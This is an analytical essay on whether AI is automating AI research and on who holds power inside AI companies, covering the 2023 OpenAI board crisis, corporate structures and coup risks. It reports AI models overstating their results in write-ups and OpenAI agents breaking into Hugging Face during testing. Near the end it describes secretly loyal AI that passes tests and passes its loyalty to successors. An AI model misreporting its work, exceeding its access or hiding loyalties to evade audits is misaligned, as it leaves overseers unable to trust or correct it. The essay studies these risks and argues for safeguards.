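*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether AI can come up with an important research idea. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

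In METR's own November tests, the models did well on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Mantell and Stewart describe a similar weakness at Epoch AI, where the best models were good at coding and data analysis but poor at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

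This is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. An assistant that writes code, runs experiments and fixes errors can make researchers much faster, even if the researchers still come up with all the important ideas. So AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though perhaps by less than a factor of two. It is not yet replacing the people who choose what to try. As long as the ideas come from people, competitors can get them by hiring those people.

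Epoch AI offers reasoning models as another explanation for faster progress. It found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time these models arrived in 2024. Reasoning models explain that earlier change well, but they are a weaker explanation for what METR found at Anthropic, because the period METR used for comparison already included a year of reasoning models.

### How to recognise a widening lead

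Amadori and colleagues describe a dominance doctrine, which holds that once AI automates AI research, any gap between the leader and the others "could only grow over time". This would show up as a follower taking longer and longer to reach levels the leader had already reached. Faster progress alone does not show that the gap is growing, because everyone may be speeding up together.

Suppose that a leader's ability starts doubling every 1.8 months while its follower's still doubles every 3.6, and that the follower starts three months behind. After a year, the leader's AI is about 18 times better by this measure, and the follower needs another 15 months to reach the level the leader has at that point. That pattern would be hard to mistake for a few good releases. First place would also stop changing hands, and the gap would grow on private tests as well as public ones.

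There is no public evidence so far of a lead created by AI that improves itself. Open-weight models are closer to the leaders than they were in 2024, the gap in hacking ability has narrowed, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep overtaking each other. The new chip rule could make Chinese companies fall further behind, but export policy would be the cause.

Anthropic's internal scores are the main reason for doubt. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and Google has not, a gap should open between them. But when METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

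Outsiders may also learn late what a company's models can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility nearly four months after that date, a delay longer than the gap Raschka measured between the best closed model and the best open one. METR knew of it only because Anthropic had let METR's staff see the data, and Anthropic decided how much of that data anyone else could see.

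## Who holds the power inside an AI company

If a company built AGI, a few people inside it would probably know first, and they could start using it before any government official had heard of it. What they did with it might depend on the leader's character, on the company's legal structure, or on people the leader cannot ignore, such as employees, investors, rivals and governments. The best evidence about all three comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and had to take him back four days later.

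### Chief executives and presidents

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who has sole authority over nuclear weapons. She accepts that Altman and Amodei cannot kill large numbers of people in half an hour, but argues that each decides as an individual whether to release models that others could later use to harm millions. She adds that some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

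The comparison with the atomic bomb makes chief executives look more secure than they are. Officers train to carry out a president's nuclear order within minutes, but a new model takes many people months to build, test and release, and any of them can object, resign or call a reporter. A company can also restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though not one whose weights it has published. A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, while removing a president takes an election, an impeachment trial or a finding that the president cannot do the job.

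In other ways a chief executive has more freedom than a president. The president's sole authority covers only the decision to order a nuclear attack, and no president has ever used it. The head of an AI company regularly decides what a model learns, who may use it and what the company does with it in private, and no electorate reviews those decisions. A company might also gain power from AGI without releasing it, so a comparison limited to releases leaves out some of the decisions that would matter most.

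### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023, OpenAI's board had unusual legal power over its chief executive, Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Any four of them could dismiss Altman.

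On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Sutskever, who did not want Altman's "finger on the button", had prepared the case against him. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors.

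Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the buyers had little reason to go ahead if the staff left. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He came back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

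The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overruled them, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so it could have rebuilt a good part of the company as one of its own departments, leaving the board in charge of a nonprofit with hardly any researchers.

OpenAI's employees, like Groves's subordinates, had the power to refuse, but they used it against the board and protected Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the company's governance structure was supposed to restrain.

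### Whether the board was right

The case for the board rests on whether Altman could be trusted. The reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than 100 people close to him, told WNYC Studios that they had found a long series of smaller incidents rather than a single "smoking gun". Some were trivial, such as Altman's claim to be a champion table-tennis player, which he says was probably a joke. Others were serious, including allegations that he had deceived directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

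Directors who meet a few times a year know mostly what the chief executive tells them. They can't oversee him if they can't believe what he says, even if no single untruth would justify firing him. This matters more at a company trying to build AGI, because the directors might have to rely on his account of a project to decide within days whether to stop it.

The case against the board is about how it handled Altman's dismissal. The directors gave Microsoft almost no warning and employees almost no explanation. Mira Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, soon joined the effort to bring Altman back. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been rushed and the directors inexperienced. An outside law firm later reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about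 the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't judge how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

Altman has defenders, and his critics disagree about his motives. Some call him Machiavellian. Farrow leans towards a milder explanation, that Altman tells people what they want to hear, and says Altman now talks about the drawbacks of being a people-pleaser. His motive matters less for oversight than it may seem, because a leader who gives each group a different account is hard to check either way.

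The board was most likely right about Altman but acted badly. The directors probably could not oversee him, but they badly misjudged how much support they needed to replace him. The employees' letter doesn't show that he was trustworthy, because many who signed it had money at stake and few had seen the board's evidence. It was still a reasonable response to directors who were risking the company without saying why.

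### Musk v. Altman

Altman's dismissal came up again in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He wanted $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable work, an end to its for-profit structure and Altman's removal from the board. If Musk had won, the court might have removed Altman, which the directors had tried and failed to do in 2023.

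Toner and McCauley testified about their decision to fire Altman. Musk argued that he and the old board had noticed the same deceptive conduct. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of the company. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that the founders had wanted no single person to control AGI, even someone with good intentions.

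Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk much the same in 2017. Altman's testimony about the principle is believable, since emails from that time support it. The testimony is harder to reconcile with November 2023, when OpenAI could not function without Altman. In 2017 Brockman had criticised himself for letting the prospect of financial returns drive his decisions, but at the trial he disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

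On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued too late was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

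The jury therefore never decided whether the founders' messages to each other had created a charitable trust, which would have legally bound them to use OpenAI's assets for its original purpose. It also did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken such a trust by ending the nonprofit board's sole control of the company, or had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI won without showing that it had kept its promises, and nobody yet knows whether a court would enforce a founder's promise to develop AGI for humanity.

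The case also shows that lawsuits are a slow way to restrain a leader. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024 and lost in 2026. During an intelligence explosion, a company could change completely in far less time.

### Who can remove a leader or stop a release

OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025, under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to balancing shareholders' interests with a public purpose. The Foundation's financial stake is only 26%, but a special share lets it control the company's board even if it sells that stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). On paper, the Foundation can replace the company's directors, who can in turn replace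 Altman.

In practice nearly the same people sit on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also directors of the company. They are the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for a second separate director. If the other nine think as company directors that Altman should stay, they are unlikely to think the opposite as directors of the Foundation.

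The agreement does let a Foundation committee, chaired by Kolter, stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee might not use this power against Altman's wishes, since its members know what happened to the directors who opposed him in 2023.

OpenAI has also recruited directors who know much more about running large companies. In July 2026 it added two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027 (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). Directors like these would be unlikely to dismiss a chief executive without warning the largest investor. They may also be less willing to dismiss a successful chief executive for reasons unrelated to the business.

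Anthropic divided power in a more complicated way before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the seven co-founders jointly own one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns another, which lets it elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the ordinary votes, and Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes.

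Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the founders' share, so Amodei cannot control it alone. Even with the support of his sister Daniela, who is also a founder, he needs two others. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders lose the share if the number of them who remain is below three for 90 days.

The trust is a stronger check, because the directors it elects could remove Amodei even if every founder objected. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. But they have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really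 control Claude* (2026). If they disliked a planned release, they could advise against it or replace directors, but they could not forbid it.

A power to appoint directors is useful only if the trustees use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October. The trust could elect four of the seven directors but had left one seat empty since May, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so the vacancy had given the deciding vote on ordinary questions to the person the trust was supposed to oversee.

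The trust agreement was not public at the time either, but loops presumed it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, which would matter greatly in a dispute. Anthropic does have to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust's directors a chance to object.

Nobody has tested these arrangements in a crisis. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the trust on its directors, but OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2023 either, and they still pressed the board to reinstate Sam Altman. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and if the founders left together, much of the staff might follow them. The trustees would have reason to find out what Amazon, Google and the employees thought before trying to remove Amodei.

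OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But the law leaves them wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit, so it does little to make directors careful if they don't already want to be. Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly.

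Google DeepMind and xAI have nothing like the Foundation or the trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose management can replace the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes between them. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more legal independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021. OpenAI's founders feared in 2017 that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, but he answered to Alphabet's management. In practice, Musk answers to nobody at xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. He runs SpaceX and has long controlled its votes.

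| Company | Who can remove its leader | Who inside can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, or the Foundation by replacing that board | Management, the board or the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Management or the board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Google's management |
| xAI | In practice, only Musk | Musk |

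Blocking a model's release would not stop the company from using it internally. A chief executive who wanted power more than revenue might keep AGI off the market, and a committee that reviews releases would then never review it.

### What one leader's delay can achieve

Less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was slowing down and had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

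*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO described pauses in launching models and an experiment with delaying their use in training. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable.

This is good evidence that public investors do not control Anthropic. Few newly listed companies would tell shareholders they had delayed their next product to meet a higher standard that nobody required. Amodei wrote that "we" had made the decision, so it may not have been his alone, but the new shareholders could not have voted it down.

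Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining probably had little effect on when anyone will build dangerous AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his median result, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small partly because Anthropic continued its other research during the delay.

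Lifland expects more from the waiting period, because it limits the use of new models in research:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

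These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the longer wait assumes developers apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. They suggest that a leader who wants to slow AI down should limit research before training runs. But a company that did so alone for long would fall behind rivals only weeks or months away. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

One leader can speed up the race more easily than slow it down, because competitors have to respond when a company moves faster but can carry on as before if it slows down.

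In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes that other AI companies will copy Anthropic's responsible practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that by leading, Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that it could set much the same example from second place.

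Altman has made similar statements about OpenAI. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, he told Axios that progress on alignment and safety would probably set the company's pace. This was a prediction, and he did not say who would make sure OpenAI kept to that pace.

Amodei wants the government to be able to stop companies from releasing models, and from training them or using them internally, under a defined procedure. Lifland disagrees with him about a great deal, and would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. But he supports this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Amodei's request counts in his favour, since such a law would limit him too, though he gives up little until Congress passes one.

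### When a leader no longer needs other people

The employees who forced Altman's return had power because OpenAI needed them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines what happens if leaders stop needing people. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and have fallen when enough of them refused to obey. If AI could do these people's work, a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy.

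Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. The leader of an AI company could train AI to be secretly loyal to the leader. Such AI would behave normally in tests, go to work in government offices and military robots, and act only once it was deployed widely enough. It would not need to control the whole army, because some past coups needed only a few battalions, as long as other units did not intervene. If AI systems also trained their successors, they could pass the loyalty on without anyone having to build it in again.

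The leaders of a project could also keep its best AI to themselves. They might then have the equivalent of millions of gifted strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone who might oppose them had only ordinary advisers. This would require a long lead over other developers. As long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain weeks or months apart, none of their leaders has such a monopoly for long.

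A leader can start to concentrate power without being greedy for it. In August 2026 Altman said that some people are so frightened of AI escaping human control that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took this as a reference to Amodei. The argument was a convenient one to make against a competitor, but the danger is real, because someone who sincerely believed that only they could keep AGI safe would have a reason to shut out the board, the government and their own colleagues.

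Suppose that in 2023 AI could already have done nine-tenths of the work at OpenAI. The company would have needed about 77 employees instead of 770. Fewer than 70 refused to sign the letter threatening to leave, so whoever controlled the AI could almost have kept the company running with them alone. If AI could have done all the work, the employees could not have put pressure on the company by threatening to leave.

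AGI would not necessarily have helped Altman in 2023. If the directors had controlled it, they could have dismissed him and ignored the staff, while he might have ignored the directors if he had controlled it himself. The advantage would go to whoever could give the AGI orders, so rules about access to the models, which hardly mattered in that dispute, could decide the next one. Microsoft would still have had some say, because someone has to run the data centres. The police would also have had some, at least until a company could resist them.

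Aschenbrenner would put one government project in charge, because he does not want "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards)" to have the nuclear button. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are warier of a single project, because it would leave no rival developer with AI good enough to resist its leaders, and those leaders would be close to the army. They recommend avoiding such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks and, if governments do create one, building in protections against a coup.

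Their other safeguards are meant to replace the refusals that people now provide:

- Developers should train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and publish the rules it follows. The rules should apply inside the company too, including to the chief executive.
- Outside auditors should look for secret loyalties, and developers should have security good enough to stop insiders from adding them.
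- Several independent bodies should have access to the most capable AI, so that no small group has it alone.
- Governments should buy AI for their armed forces from more than one supplier, and require it to obey the law instead of any particular official.

An AI that refuses illegal orders could be a better check on a company's leader than employees are. It would not have shares to sell or a career to protect, and every copy would refuse. But a developer can retrain a model more quickly than it can change the minds of hundreds of employees. The safeguard therefore works only if the leader cannot change the model alone or use a version that would obey illegal orders. Auditors might also miss a loyalty that the developer had hidden well in the model.

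Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who might notice if an executive were using a model in ways the board did not know about. For now Anthropic admits them voluntarily, and a leader planning a coup would presumably keep them out. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to admit them.

Truman kept the bomb from the generals by placing it in civilian custody, which suggests a stronger protection for an AI company. The company could divide control of its best model, so that retraining it or removing its rules would require the agreement of several people whom the chief executive could not dismiss.
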